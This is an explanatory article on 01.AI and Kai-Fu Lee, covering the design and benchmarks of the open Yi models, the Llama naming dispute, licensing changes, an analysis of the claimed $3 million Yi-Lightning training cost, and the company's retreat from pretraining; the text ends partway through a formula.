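# Kai-Fu Lee and 01.AI: the open Yi models, the cost of pretraining and the switch to DeepSeek

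## 01.AI and its open Yi models

01.AI is an artificial intelligence company in Beijing that Kai-Fu Lee founded in 2023 to train large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It is best known for the Yi models, which it released for anyone to download starting in November 2023. It has since stopped training large models and now adapts other companies' models for businesses and governments.

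Lee was born in Taiwan and became known as a speech-recognition researcher. According to SiliconANGLE's *01.AI, led by AI pioneer Kai-Fu Lee, achieves $1B+ valuation* (2023), he later set up Microsoft's research laboratory in China and Google's Chinese business, and in 2009 started the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures, which he still ran when he became chief executive of 01.AI.

Kai-Fu Lee told Bloomberg in November 2023 that he had begun assembling a team in March of that year and started operations in June (The Edge Singapore, *AI pioneer Kai-Fu Lee builds US$1 bil startup in eight months*). By November 01.AI had more than 100 staff and a valuation above $1 billion, after a funding round that included the cloud division of Alibaba, the Chinese internet group. It had released one family of models, which it gave away. 01.AI spent much of its early money on chips. The US government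 had barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the ban in October 2023, so 01.AI stockpiled them, partly with money borrowed from Sinovation. "We basically bet the farm and overspent our original bank account," Lee said. Liao (2023), in *Kaifu Lee's 01.AI Becomes Unicorn, Debuts ChatGPT-Like Model, Report Says*, put the company's debts before the round at tens of millions of dollars.

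A few terms help explain what 01.AI was giving away. A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict what comes next in a passage of text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and usually most compute-heavy stage, developers run the model over a huge corpus and repeatedly adjust the parameters to make the correct next token more likely. The result is a foundation model (or base model), which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning, which is further and much cheaper training, turns it into a chatbot or adapts it to some other task. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference.

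01.AI made both open-weight and proprietary models. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware may download and run them under a licence. The maker of a proprietary model keeps the parameters private and sells access, often through an API, which lets developers send text to the maker's servers and pay by the token. Publishing the parameters does not change the cost of training a model.

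### The design of Yi-34B

01.AI uploaded the first Yi models to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, on 1 and 2 November 2023 (*Commit History*, 2023). It announced them on 6 November, in two sizes of 6 billion and 34 billion parameters. According to *Yi*, the technical report 01.AI published the following March (Young, Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), the company chose the larger size because it wanted the biggest model that would still run on a consumer graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes of memory.

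Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so 34 billion parameters take 68 gigabytes, which requires a data-centre chip or several consumer cards. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits (a step called quantization) reduces the weights to 17 gigabytes and leaves about 7 gigabytes on the card for everything else. A model with 70 billion parameters would need 35 gigabytes at the same precision, too much for the card. The rounding lowers the model's scores slightly. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, the 4-bit chat model scored 72.4 against 73.5 for the full version when each question came with five worked examples, and 65.8 against 67.6 without examples. These losses are slightly larger than the "less than 1%" that the report's text gives as typical.

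The remaining 7 gigabytes matter because a model also needs memory for the conversation. For every token so far, it stores lists of numbers called "keys" and "values". It compares each new token's "query" with the keys to decide how much weight to give each value. In the original transformer design, each of the model's parallel attention units, or heads, has its own keys and values. Yi uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set. Yi-34B has 56 query heads and only 8 key-value heads, so it stores one-seventh as many keys and values. With 60 layers and 128 numbers per head, each token requires 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 = 122,880 numbers. 01.AI stored each number in one byte, so a conversation of 4,096 tokens occupies about half a gigabyte. Without the sharing, it would occupy about 3.5 gigabytes, half of the remaining memory.

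01.AI also deliberately trained the model for longer than was efficient. Scaling laws are measured relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power, and they imply a best balance between parameters and tokens for any given training budget. Young and colleagues put the balance for a model of this size at around 1 trillion tokens, but they used 3.1 trillion. Since training compute grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens, the same budget at the balance they cite (about 30 tokens per parameter) would have paid for a model of about 60 billion parameters, trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens. According to the scaling laws, that model should have been somewhat better, but it would have cost nearly twice as much to run and would not have fitted on the card. Other people pay most of the cost of running an open-weight model, so 01.AI was spending its own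 training budget largely to save its users money.

The team put most of its engineering effort into the data. It started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and removed pages by rules (blocked sites, garbled text, too many repeated phrases). It then scored pages with small models, including one that favoured pages resembling Wikipedia and others that caught incoherent or toxic text. This mattered most for the Chinese part of the archive, which held so much pornography and gambling. The team then grouped pages by meaning, threw out poor groups and deleted duplicates. Young and colleagues say they would rather have 3 trillion tokens cleaned in this way than 10 trillion without extensive filtering, and they credit data quality above all for Yi's results. The claim is plausible, but their evidence is thin because they mainly compare Yi with other companies' models, which differ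 from it in many other ways. One is the much larger Falcon 180B, whose data they describe as "presumably" of lower quality.

01.AI fine-tuned the chat version on fewer than 10,000 example conversations, each of which its own engineers checked and rewrote over several rounds. Training ran for 300 steps of 64 examples, so the model went through the set about twice. In early experiments, this small set gave better results than open datasets of several hundred thousand entries. But the successor released in May 2024, *Yi-1.5-34B-Chat*, was fine-tuned on 3 million samples, according to its model card.

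The last extension raised the context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, from 4,096 tokens to 200,000. The team continued pretraining the base models on about 5 billion tokens with extra long documents, mostly books (one passage of the report gives 10 billion). Either figure is a tiny fraction of the original 3.1 trillion, and Young and colleagues conclude that the ability was already latent in the base model. The longer version could find a single planted sentence almost anywhere in a long document, a test they consider fairly easy, and its MMLU score fell only from 76.3 to 75.6. By the calculation above, the keys and values for 200,000 tokens take up almost 25 gigabytes in addition to the weights, so the model is not suited to a home computer.

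### How it compared in 2023

Yi-34B's natural rivals were Meta's Llama 2 70B and Falcon 180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Both were open-weight models and much larger than Yi-34B. The figures below come from 01.AI's technical report and include GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT, for comparison.

| Test | Yi-34B | Llama 2 70B | Falcon 180B | GPT-3.5 |
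|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in English) | 76.3 | 69.7 | 70.4 | 69.1 |
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 81.4 | 50.1 | 57.8 | 52.5 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 80.7 | 72.7 | 74.4 | 83.1 |
| BBH (hard reasoning problems) | 54.3 | 64.9 | 54.0 | 70.1 |
| Mathematics | 40.8 | 35.2 | – | 35.6 |
| Code | 32.1 | 38.4 | – | 54.8 |

Yi's impressive result was on MMLU, where it beat Llama 2, a model with twice its parameters, by more than six points. Its huge lead in Chinese is less impressive, since 01.AI had built a bilingual corpus and Meta had not. Yi was behind Llama 2 on hard reasoning and code. The reasoning gap did not appear in the figures 01.AI published at release, which put Llama 2 at 51.2 on BBH, below Yi; the later report gives Llama 2 a score of 64.9. Young and colleagues explain that they deliberately kept the share of code and mathematics in the corpus low, expecting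 to add more of both later.

01.AI ran some of these tests itself and copied other scores from public sources, so small differences between scores are unreliable. But outside evidence supported the results. Hugging Face ranked Yi-34B first among pretrained base models in early November. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two anonymous answers, the chat version was rated 1110 in December 2023, against 1077 for Llama 2 70B, 1117 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1243 for GPT-4 Turbo. Under the usual formula for such ratings, Yi would win about 55% of its comparisons with Llama 2, roughly half with GPT-3.5 and about a third with GPT-4 Turbo.

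Yi-34B was probably the best open-weight base model of its kind for a short time, and about as good as the free version of ChatGPT had been a year earlier. By July 2026, when the Beijing startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, Fortune (2026) was describing Chinese models as competitive with American ones on capability and far cheaper.

### The Llama dispute

Within days of the release, Yi's origins came into question. Eric Hartford, a developer who posts on Hugging Face as ehartford, thanked the team for an "excellent model" and pointed out that its architecture was exactly that of Llama except for the names of two tensors (blocks of numbers inside the model). The tensors named "input_layernorm" and "post_attention_layernorm" in Llama's code were named "ln1" and "ln2" in Yi. Hartford's request was practical, because developers had written many tools for Llama that look up tensors by name, and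 the two unfamiliar names were enough to break them. Another user, chargoddard, posted a copy called *Yi-34B-Llama* with the names changed back.

Others saw the renaming as an attempt at concealment, and 01.AI's first public answer did not allay their suspicion. The company told Chinese outlets that Yi's design was based on the proven structure of GPT (TechNode, 2023). Richard Lin, who ran the open-source side of the Yi team, gave a more direct answer on Hugging Face. Lin wrote that engineers had renamed the parts during training experiments and forgotten to change them back, apologised and promised a fix. The *Commit History* shows new weight files, labelled "compatible with Llama", on 15 November. In the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits 'oversight' in changing name of AI model*, the company also denied intending to hide the model's source. Hartford told the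 newspaper that sharing code and architectures was normal among open-source developers, but an anonymous entrepreneur in Hangzhou compared the practice to using a research paper, which should be cited.

One participant in the Hugging Face thread also raised a legal objection, arguing that Meta's licence covered Llama's code as well as its weights and forbade using either to improve a competing model. On this view, putting Yi in Llama's exact format would make it a derivative of Llama, subject to Meta's conditions, including the need for Meta's permission above 700 million monthly users. A contributor to Transformers, the Hugging Face software library that most people used to run such models, replied that the library's own Llama code did not fall under Meta's licence. If that is right, the objection fails, because nobody needed Meta's code to run Yi.

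The matter came up again in February 2024, when the New York Times wrote that Lee's startup had "built on Meta's technology, training its system with new data", which suggested that 01.AI had started from Meta's trained model. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains its own open language models, replied that an architecture is the plan of the calculation, and that nearly all language models by then followed much the same plan. Others had invented the parts of Llama 2 that differed from the original Transformer of 2017. Researchers at Google, for instance, had proposed grouped-query attention, and a Chinese company, Zhuiyi, had proposed the method for tracking word positions. Models differ mostly in their data and training, and Meta had disclosed almost nothing about its data. 01.AI had to assemble its own corpus, build its own training system and pay for the whole training run.

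EleutherAI has the stronger argument, and details of the models support it. Yi's vocabulary is twice the size of Llama's, and the 6-billion-parameter Yi uses grouped-query attention, which the smaller Llama 2 models do not. Many of the weight matrices therefore have different shapes, so 01.AI could not simply have copied them from Llama. Still, Young and colleagues write that Yi's code is based on Llama's implementation, which 01.AI could have acknowledged on the first day. The company borrowed Llama's design and some of its code, but paid for pretraining, the expensive part, itself.

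### The licences, and the models 01.AI kept

In the Bloomberg interview, Lee said 01.AI released its model openly because most developers cannot afford the largest models or do not need them. He also wanted to compete with Llama 2, which he said had been the "gold standard", by offering "a superior alternative not just for China but for the global market". He said the company was also working on a model of more than 100 billion parameters and, as a second line of business, would offer customers proprietary models, which it would measure against GPT-4.

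The first licence reflected this caution. Research use was free. Businesses had to apply, but *01.AI Yi Model Commercial License Application* (2023), dated 23 November, gave them permission immediately and without charge. They could not use Yi for military purposes or to develop competing products substantially similar to it. Their products had to add substantial functions of their own, and their permission lapsed unless they wrote to 01.AI every two years to say they wished to continue. 01.AI could also withdraw permission from anyone who sued it over the models. In a Hugging Face thread titled *License*, one user asked for a standard open-source licence and reported that some people were avoiding the model because of its terms.

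01.AI gave way on licensing in the spring of 2024. On 13 May it released Yi-1.5 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits almost any use, including commercial competition, as long as the user keeps the notices. The older models had moved to the same licence by 28 June, since a copy of Yi-34B's page saved that day lists it. In *update license in readme.md*, an employee posting as Chen-01AI told developers that the change covered the whole Yi series and would allow freer use and distribution.

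01.AI released the weights of Yi-1.5 and Yi-Coder, a later model for programmers, so outsiders could run and modify both models. They could not reproduce them, because 01.AI did not release the whole training process. The European Open Source AI Index's *Yi* entry lists the training data of the Yi-1.5 base model as undocumented, and the index found no training code for Yi-Coder.

| Model | Released | Access |
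|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B and Yi-34B | November 2023 | Open weights; Yi licence, later Apache 2.0 |
| Yi-VL (text and images) | January 2024 | Open weights; Yi licence, later Apache 2.0 |
| Yi-9B | March 2024 | Open weights; Yi licence, later Apache 2.0 |
| Yi-1.5 (6B, 9B and 34B) | May 2024 | Open weights; Apache 2.0 |
| Yi-Large | May 2024 | API only |
| Yi-Coder | September 2024 | Open weights; Apache 2.0 |
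| Yi-Lightning | October 2024 | API only |

01.AI built several of its later open models by extending earlier ones, which took relatively little compute. For Yi-9B, it duplicated 16 of the 32 layers of Yi-6B and trained the enlarged model on another 800 billion tokens, which took roughly 7% of the compute used to train Yi-34B. Yi-9B scored 39.0 on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, and Yi-34B scored 23.2. 01.AI later built Yi-Coder from Yi-9B. Yi-1.5 was the original Yi with 500 billion more tokens of pretraining and the larger fine-tuning set.

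01.AI introduced Yi-Large, a larger proprietary model for business customers, on the same day as Yi-1.5. Fortune (2024) reported an API price of $2.50 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Yi-Lightning, a mixture-of-experts model, was also available only through the API. Lee later made a much-quoted claim about its training cost.

The largest open Yi language model had 34 billion parameters. The open releases look like advertising for the company and a way to win over developers. They worked as advertising, since Yi-34B put a five-month-old company at the top of a global ranking in the week it announced its valuation. The timing of the licence change fits this reading. Yi-34B's terms kept competitors from building on it while it was 01.AI's best model, and the company moved to Apache 2.0 when it had a better one to sell. Chen's explanation, wider use, may also be true.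 But a free model brings in no licence fees, and any cloud company could host Yi and keep the revenue. 01.AI had to fund pretraining with money from customers of its proprietary models, who could switch to a cheaper API whenever a rival offered one.

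## What Lee said a training run costs

On 16 October 2024 Lee introduced Yi-Lightning, 01.AI's new flagship proprietary model. He told reporters that pretraining it had taken 2,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) a month and a half and cost a little over $3 million, according to TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024). Lee was responding to reports that some of the "six AI tigers", China's best-known model startups, had given up pretraining. The six were Zhipu (now Z.ai), Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. Lee promised that 01.AI would never give up pretraining, and said all six could afford it because a production run cost only $3 million to $4 million.

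Lee put this figure at 1% to 2% of the cost of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company trained GPT-4 rival with just 2,000 GPUs*, he also contrasted it with the $80 million to $100 million he said OpenAI had spent on GPT-4. GPT-4 is a poor comparison because OpenAI released it 19 months before Yi-Lightning, and 01.AI could use what the field had learned in between. *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026) put the cost of training leading Chinese models at roughly a tenth of their overseas rivals' cost, a much larger share than the one-thirtieth implied by Lee's comparison with GPT-4.

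### How good the model was

Yi-Lightning entered Chatbot Arena in joint sixth place, level with xAI's Grok-2. Its rating was 1287, against 1285 for the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released in May. Lee concluded that 01.AI was only five months behind OpenAI. But under the usual formula, a two-point lead means winning 50.3% of comparisons, so Yi-Lightning had only drawn level with the May model. It ranked higher in some categories, including second in Chinese and third in mathematics.

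The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) acknowledges a "notable disparity" between this ranking and the model's results on academic benchmarks. The table gives some of 01.AI's figures. GPT-4o graded the answers on the last two tests, and the other tests use fixed answers or automatic checks.

| Test | Yi-Lightning | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
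| GPQA (hard science questions) | 50.9 | 49.1 | 53.0 | 51.9 | 57.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 76.4 | 82.7 | 67.7 | 76.0 | 74.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 83.5 | 86.0 | 84.1 | 90.5 | 88.3 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 81.9 | 86.0 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.5 |
| WildBench (real users' requests) | 65.1 | 59.9 | 51.6 | 59.3 | 54.7 |
| Arena-Hard (hard users' requests) | 91.8 | 90.5 | 71.2 | 92.9 | 85.6 |

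01.AI compared Yi-Lightning with five open-weight models on eight tests. Yi-Lightning beat all five on each of the four tests that GPT-4o marked, but came first on none of the other four. 01.AI says its engineers cared more about their own human ratings than about benchmarks. For example, they did not force the model to put its mathematical answers in the format that automatic graders expect. That could lower its score on MATH, but it doesn't explain the programming or instruction-following results.

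The training method probably explains more. 01.AI trained a separate model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. It then had Yi-Lightning write 16 answers to each prompt, and trained it to favour the one with the highest predicted score over the one with the lowest. Chatbot Arena measures much the same preferences, so the ranking is good evidence that people liked Yi-Lightning's answers about as much as GPT-4o's, but weaker evidence that it was equally capable.

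### What made it cheap

01.AI charged 0.99 yuan, or about 14 cents, per million tokens, less than a tenth of what it had charged for Yi-Large five months earlier. Lee said the new price included a small profit, and Tom's Hardware reported that he put 01.AI's inference cost at 10 cents per million tokens. If both numbers refer to the same service, 01.AI earned about 4 cents per million tokens and would have needed to sell about 75 trillion tokens to recover even $3 million.

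Much of the saving came from the mixture-of-experts design. An ordinary language model uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture of experts, many of the layers' parameters are divided among small separate networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. The amount of computation depends mainly on the smaller number, in both training and inference. 01.AI did not publish either number for Yi-Lightning.

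The difficulty with this design is that the experts sit on different chips. If the router sends too many tokens to one expert, the chip that holds it falls behind and the others wait. The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

N is the number of experts, f is the fraction of tokens that an expert receives, and P is the average probability that the router gives that expert. With eight experts and a perfectly even load, each f and P is 1/8 and the penalty is 1. If every token goes to a single expert, the penalty is 8.

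01.AI found this penalty too strict when applied to each expert separately. An even load keeps the chips busy but stops the router from favouring the experts best suited to a text. The company therefore put most of the weight on similar penalties calculated over groups of experts spread across chips, and over smaller partitions within each group. It gave the per-expert penalty only a thousandth of the weight of the partition penalty. 01.AI also split its experts into smaller units to combine them more flexibly, but stopped when further splitting slowed training too much.

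The other main saving was in memory. In most models, every layer stores keys and values for every token of the conversation. 01.AI observed that most attention heads attend mainly to nearby text. In Yi-Lightning, three out of every four layers therefore use sliding-window attention, which covers only a fixed number of recent tokens. The fourth uses full attention, which covers the whole conversation. Consecutive full-attention layers also share one set of keys and values, which halves their storage.

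These changes leave only a quarter of the layers with a store that grows with the conversation, and they halve the store in those layers. In very long conversations, memory use therefore approaches one-eighth of the original, a saving of 87.5%. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* gives a saving of up to 82.8%. The sliding windows would account for the difference if each covered one-sixteenth of the conversation, for example 4,096 tokens out of the model's maximum of about 65,000.

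These memory savings mainly explain the low price to customers, because serving many long conversations at once takes a lot of memory. They did less to keep the training cost down to $3 million. 01.AI reports that the sliding windows sped up training on long documents by as much as 70%, but that was a short final stage of 20 billion tokens. Reliability mattered more to the main run. 01.AI cut the time it took to save a copy of the model's state from several minutes to between three and five seconds, and says its cluster spent over 99% of its time on useful work.

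### Checking the $3 million

Running 2,000 GPUs for 45 days takes 2,000 × 45 × 24 = 2.16 million GPU-hours. That works out to about $1.40 per GPU-hour at $3 million and about $1.85 at $4 million, the top of Lee's range.

Rents in China at the time were close to this. KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic* reported in October 2024 that the monthly rent of Nvidia's H100 had fallen from between 120,000 and 180,000 yuan early in the year to about 75,000 yuan ($10,500). The article gives this as the price of one card, which can't be right, since three months' rent would then pay for the chip. TechSpot gives the same 75,000 yuan for a server with eight H100s, which works out at about $1.80 per GPU-hour, down from between $2.90 and $4.30 early in the year.

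The 2.16 million GPU-hours would have cost $3.9 million at the autumn rate and between $6 million and $9 million at the rates of early 2024. 01.AI must have trained the model between those dates, since its corpus includes web pages collected up to early 2024. Lee's figure is therefore at the low end of what a company renting GPUs would have paid, though a long contract or favorable terms from a supplier could easily explain the difference.

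The cost of training DeepSeek-V3 is better documented. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company used 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. It assumed a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, for a total of $5.576 million. At the same rent, Yi-Lightning's run would have cost $4.3 million. 01.AI used about three-quarters as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek, but more than half of the difference in cost comes from the hourly rate.

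Outsiders can check DeepSeek's total because the company published the model's size and the amount of training data, 14.8 trillion tokens. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a general formula to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. Nobody can do the same for Yi-Lightning, because 01.AI published neither number.

A rougher check is to compare the amount of computation with that of other models. H100 and H800 chips can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, but training on H800s typically achieves only 15% to 35% of that. Yi-Lightning's 2.16 million GPU-hours would therefore give between 1.2 × 10²⁴ and 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb, which gives 0.6 × 10²⁴ for Yi-34B and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3. Yi-Lightning's run would then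 have been two to four times as large as Yi-34B's and somewhat smaller than DeepSeek-V3's. That seems about right for a model of its quality, and there is little reason to doubt Lee's account of the run itself.

Tom's Hardware was more sceptical. It wrote that the numbers "do not add up", because an H100 costs around $30,000 and 2,000 of them would cost $6 million. The correct total is $60 million, but the objection fails even with that figure, because 01.AI did not use up the chips in 45 days. If a $30,000 chip lasts four years, its purchase price comes to about 86 cents an hour. For this run that is less than $2 million, which leaves over $1 million for electricity, networking and everything else.

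A stronger objection is that the $3 million leaves out most of the work. Lee called it the cost of a "production run". The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that its total excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. 01.AI ran such experiments too, trying out many mixtures of training data, testing how finely to split the experts and training separate models just to judge the quality of its preference data. It also used several unnamed "advanced models" to write example answers for fine-tuning.

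### Whether 01.AI owned its chips

Lee's statements about 01.AI's chips are hard to reconcile. In November 2023 he said the company had stockpiled enough Nvidia chips for 18 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI Firm Stockpiled 18 Months of Nvidia GPUs Before Export Ban*. Sinovation Ventures' account of the company's founding describes 01.AI as building a cluster of several thousand GPUs. By May 2024 Alibaba had supplied more H100s and 01.AI had added some H800s, according to Rai (2024), in *China is still waiting for its ‘ChatGPT moment’*. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* mentions "our large-scale GPU cluster, XCloud".

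But in January 2025, when the Chinese outlet 36Kr asked Lee about a rumour that 01.AI had sold its GPUs to Alibaba, he replied, "We don't own GPUs, so it's impossible for us to sell them." He said the company trained its models on cloud services. KrASIA published the interview in English as *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*.

Both statements could be true. 01.AI may have sold its chips, or passed them to another company and rented them back, before January 2025. Or a cloud provider may have owned them all along, and 01.AI paid in advance to reserve them. 01.AI's loan from Sinovation for the stockpile fits a purchase better, but Lee did not explain the discrepancy in the interview.

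01.AI had bought or reserved chips for 18 months, and pretraining Yi-Lightning took only one and a half months. The $3 million is probably that run's share of a much larger bill, which 01.AI had to pay whether or not the chips were producing a model it could sell.

### The cost of a year

In January 2025, Lee estimated in an interview with the Chinese outlet LatePost that a startup that wanted to keep training huge models would need 5,000 or 10,000 chips, at a cost of $200 million to $300 million a year. That is about 65 to 100 times the price he had given for one run. The interview appeared in English as Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025).

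Part of this gap comes from different hourly prices. Over a full year, $200 million for 5,000 chips is about $4.60 per GPU-hour, and $300 million for 10,000 is about $3.40. At the $1.40 implied by the Yi-Lightning figure, the same chips would cost about $60 million to $120 million a year, or 20 to 40 times as much as the run. Lee did not say what his estimate included. It might also cover staff and data, or the purchase of the chips, since 10,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $300 million.

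Even the lower figures were high relative to 01.AI's revenue, which was a little over 100 million yuan ($14 million) in 2024 and an audited 250 million yuan (about $35 million) in 2025, according to Huxiu's *李开复为零一万物讲新故事* (2026). A single run at $3 million would have cost about a fifth of the 2024 revenue. A year of training would have cost 14 to 21 times that revenue at Lee's estimate, and at least four times at the cheaper hourly rate. Lee said that a startup whose losses were five, ten or twenty times its revenue would have no answer when investors asked how it would make money.

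Later disclosures by two of the other tigers suggest that Lee's estimate was realistic. MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish their spending on research computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that MiniMax had spent $141 million over four quarters and Z.ai $216 million. Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs of released models accounted for 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion in 2024. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

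The shares are rough because they depend on assumptions about rents and how efficiently each company used its chips. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded. But final runs took less than half of the money at all three companies, even though the companies differ greatly in size.

If 01.AI's spending followed the same pattern, a $3 million run would have come with $10 million to $28 million of other research computing, still far short of $200 million. The rest of the difference comes from the number and size of the runs. By Denain and Wu's estimates, MiniMax spent about $32 million on final runs and Z.ai about $27 million. Either amount would pay for roughly ten runs at Yi-Lightning's price. So a company could truthfully say that one of its models cost $3 million and still need $200 million a year to keep making new ones.

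To stay at the frontier, a startup has to be able to pay for training year after year, because a good model does not stay competitive for long. Lee told TMTPost that remaining about six months behind the leaders was already a good result for a company with 2,000 GPUs when others had 100,000. To stay that close, 01.AI would have had to keep improving its models as fast as OpenAI did. DeepSeek released V3 with open weights within about ten weeks of Yi-Lightning's launch. V3 scored 59.1 on GPQA, against Yi-Lightning's 50.9, though the two companies may have run the test differently.

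Lee was probably right that all six tigers could afford a $3 million run. But 01.AI raised $250 million in its main funding round, which Alibaba led, and by Lee's later estimate that would have paid for about one year of chips.

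## Why 01.AI stopped training large models

01.AI began to retreat from large models while it was still raising its $250 million round. When it released Yi-Large in May 2024, Lee said the company was nearing profitability and would close the second part of the round within a few weeks, Fortune reported. He also told LatePost that 01.AI planned an even larger model, Yi-X-Large. He wanted the company to become the Microsoft of the artificial general intelligence (AGI) era. AGI usually means AI that can do most valuable work better than people.

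01.AI dropped Yi-X-Large in May or June 2024, according to Lee's January 2025 interview with LatePost, which Wallstreetcn carried in English. He said the team had realised that Yi-Large was neither fast nor cheap, and chose to build a company that made money rather than use more chips on a bigger model. It was already working on the cheaper design that became Yi-Lightning. Lee said that by the third quarter 01.AI saw that it had to leave very large models to others, and it then began discussing this with Alibaba.

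This history makes Lee's October pledge never to abandon pretraining look less convincing. According to KrASIA, 36Kr had reported that two unnamed companies among the six tigers had cut back their pretraining teams and turned to applications. Lee made the pledge in response, while launching a newly pretrained model, so it had some substance. But 01.AI had given up its largest project months earlier and may already have been talking to Alibaba. Lee also conceded to TMTPost that fewer and fewer companies might do pretraining in future.

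Lee defended the company's structure until shortly before he broke it up. At a conference in late November, he said that 01.AI's models were cheap because the same company designed the models, the applications and the infrastructure (the software that makes thousands of chips work together). He argued in KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee on AI's next frontier* that separate teams would be less efficient. On 7 December he was still promising "the fastest and most cost-effective models", according to Sun's *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee* (2024). In mid-December, 01.AI told its pretraining and infrastructure staff that they were moving.

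### The laboratory with Alibaba

The staff were to join an "Industry Large Model Joint Laboratory", which 01.AI had set up with Alibaba Cloud and which Alibaba led. By late December, the pretraining staff had offers from Tongyi, Alibaba's model division, and the infrastructure staff had offers from Alibaba Cloud. Most of both teams became Alibaba employees. Lee said 01.AI kept a small pretraining team and a small infrastructure team.

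36Kr described the same events more harshly. According to TechNode's summary (2025), 01.AI laid off both teams entirely, including its people in Silicon Valley, and Alibaba's offers came afterwards. Lee said the laboratory suited people who still wanted to pursue AGI. But KrASIA reported that he declined to go into details when 36Kr asked whether they could have stayed at 01.AI.

On 6 January 2025 a rumour spread online that 01.AI had sold the two teams to Alibaba. Lee replied on WeChat that the company was not selling its pretraining team, infrastructure or computing resources, as Wu and Lu (2025) reported for Yicai, a Chinese business news service. He told LatePost that 01.AI had not sought to be acquired and that the arrangement was not an acquisition of its assets. He would not say whether Alibaba had paid anything.

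01.AI remained an independent company, so nothing contradicts the denial in its narrow sense. But the rumour was right about the main point, because most of the people who could have built a successor to Yi-Lightning now worked for 01.AI's biggest backer, which had its own family of models.

Lee insisted that pretraining would continue on a smaller scale. He told 36Kr that no future model would be larger than Yi-Lightning, and told LatePost that a second version of Yi-Lightning was under way. About ten weeks later, in March 2025, he told the South China Morning Post that only companies with hundreds of millions of users could justify pretraining a model. He said Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek and ByteDance could, "but the rest of us can't". The Decoder's *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman "probably not sleeping well"*, which quotes the interview, reported that 01.AI had given up training its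 own models and now relied entirely on DeepSeek's.

It is hard to say exactly when the training ended. On 17 March, *AI Unicorn 01.AI Launches WanZhi Large Model Platform to Drive DeepSeek Adoption* (Zhang, 2025) still described 01.AI as concentrating on light models such as Yi-Lightning. The Korea Times (2025) reported only that the company had turned away from training large-scale models. The small remaining team may have continued for a while, but by then Lee was no longer presenting its work as the company's future.

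### Could only large companies pay?

Lee gave LatePost three reasons for the change: only large companies could afford very large models, scaling was slowing down, and investors had begun to ask for revenue.

Lee said that a startup spending $500 million a year would face hard questions even if it had raised more than $1 billion. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly planned to spend $7 billion on AI in 2025, more than all the leading Chinese model startups had raised combined. Only three months earlier, Lee had said that neither funding nor chips would be a problem for the six tigers, but he was then considering the cost of a single training run rather than a year of training.

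DeepSeek is a counterexample. It was a small company, and its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund paid for its early models. In 2026 it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round, according to 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026). Liang put in about 20 billion yuan, and the internet group Tencent about 10 billion. A small company could therefore keep training models, but it needed access to the kind of money Lee had described.

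Lee adjusted his argument as DeepSeek rose. In March, he judged whether a company should train its own models by how many users it had. This makes sense because training costs the same however many people use the model. At $200 million a year, it costs $2 per user for a company with 100 million users and $200 per user for a company with a million. By July 2026, Lee was saying that training from scratch made sense only for companies with "essentially bottomless balance sheets", according to The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* (2026).

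### Was scaling slowing down?

Lee said that by September or October 2024 the returns to scale were clearly diminishing. He told LatePost that going from one chip to ten might bring the value of 9.5 chips, but going from 100,000 to a million might bring the value of only 300,000. In this illustration, the extra 900,000 chips add the value of 200,000, or about 22 cents' worth of useful computing for each extra dollar. He added that developers were running out of internet text to train on, a point he credited to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI.

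But diminishing returns are part of what scaling laws predict. These laws usually relate a model's prediction error to computing power C by a formula such as:

error = a × C^(−0.05)

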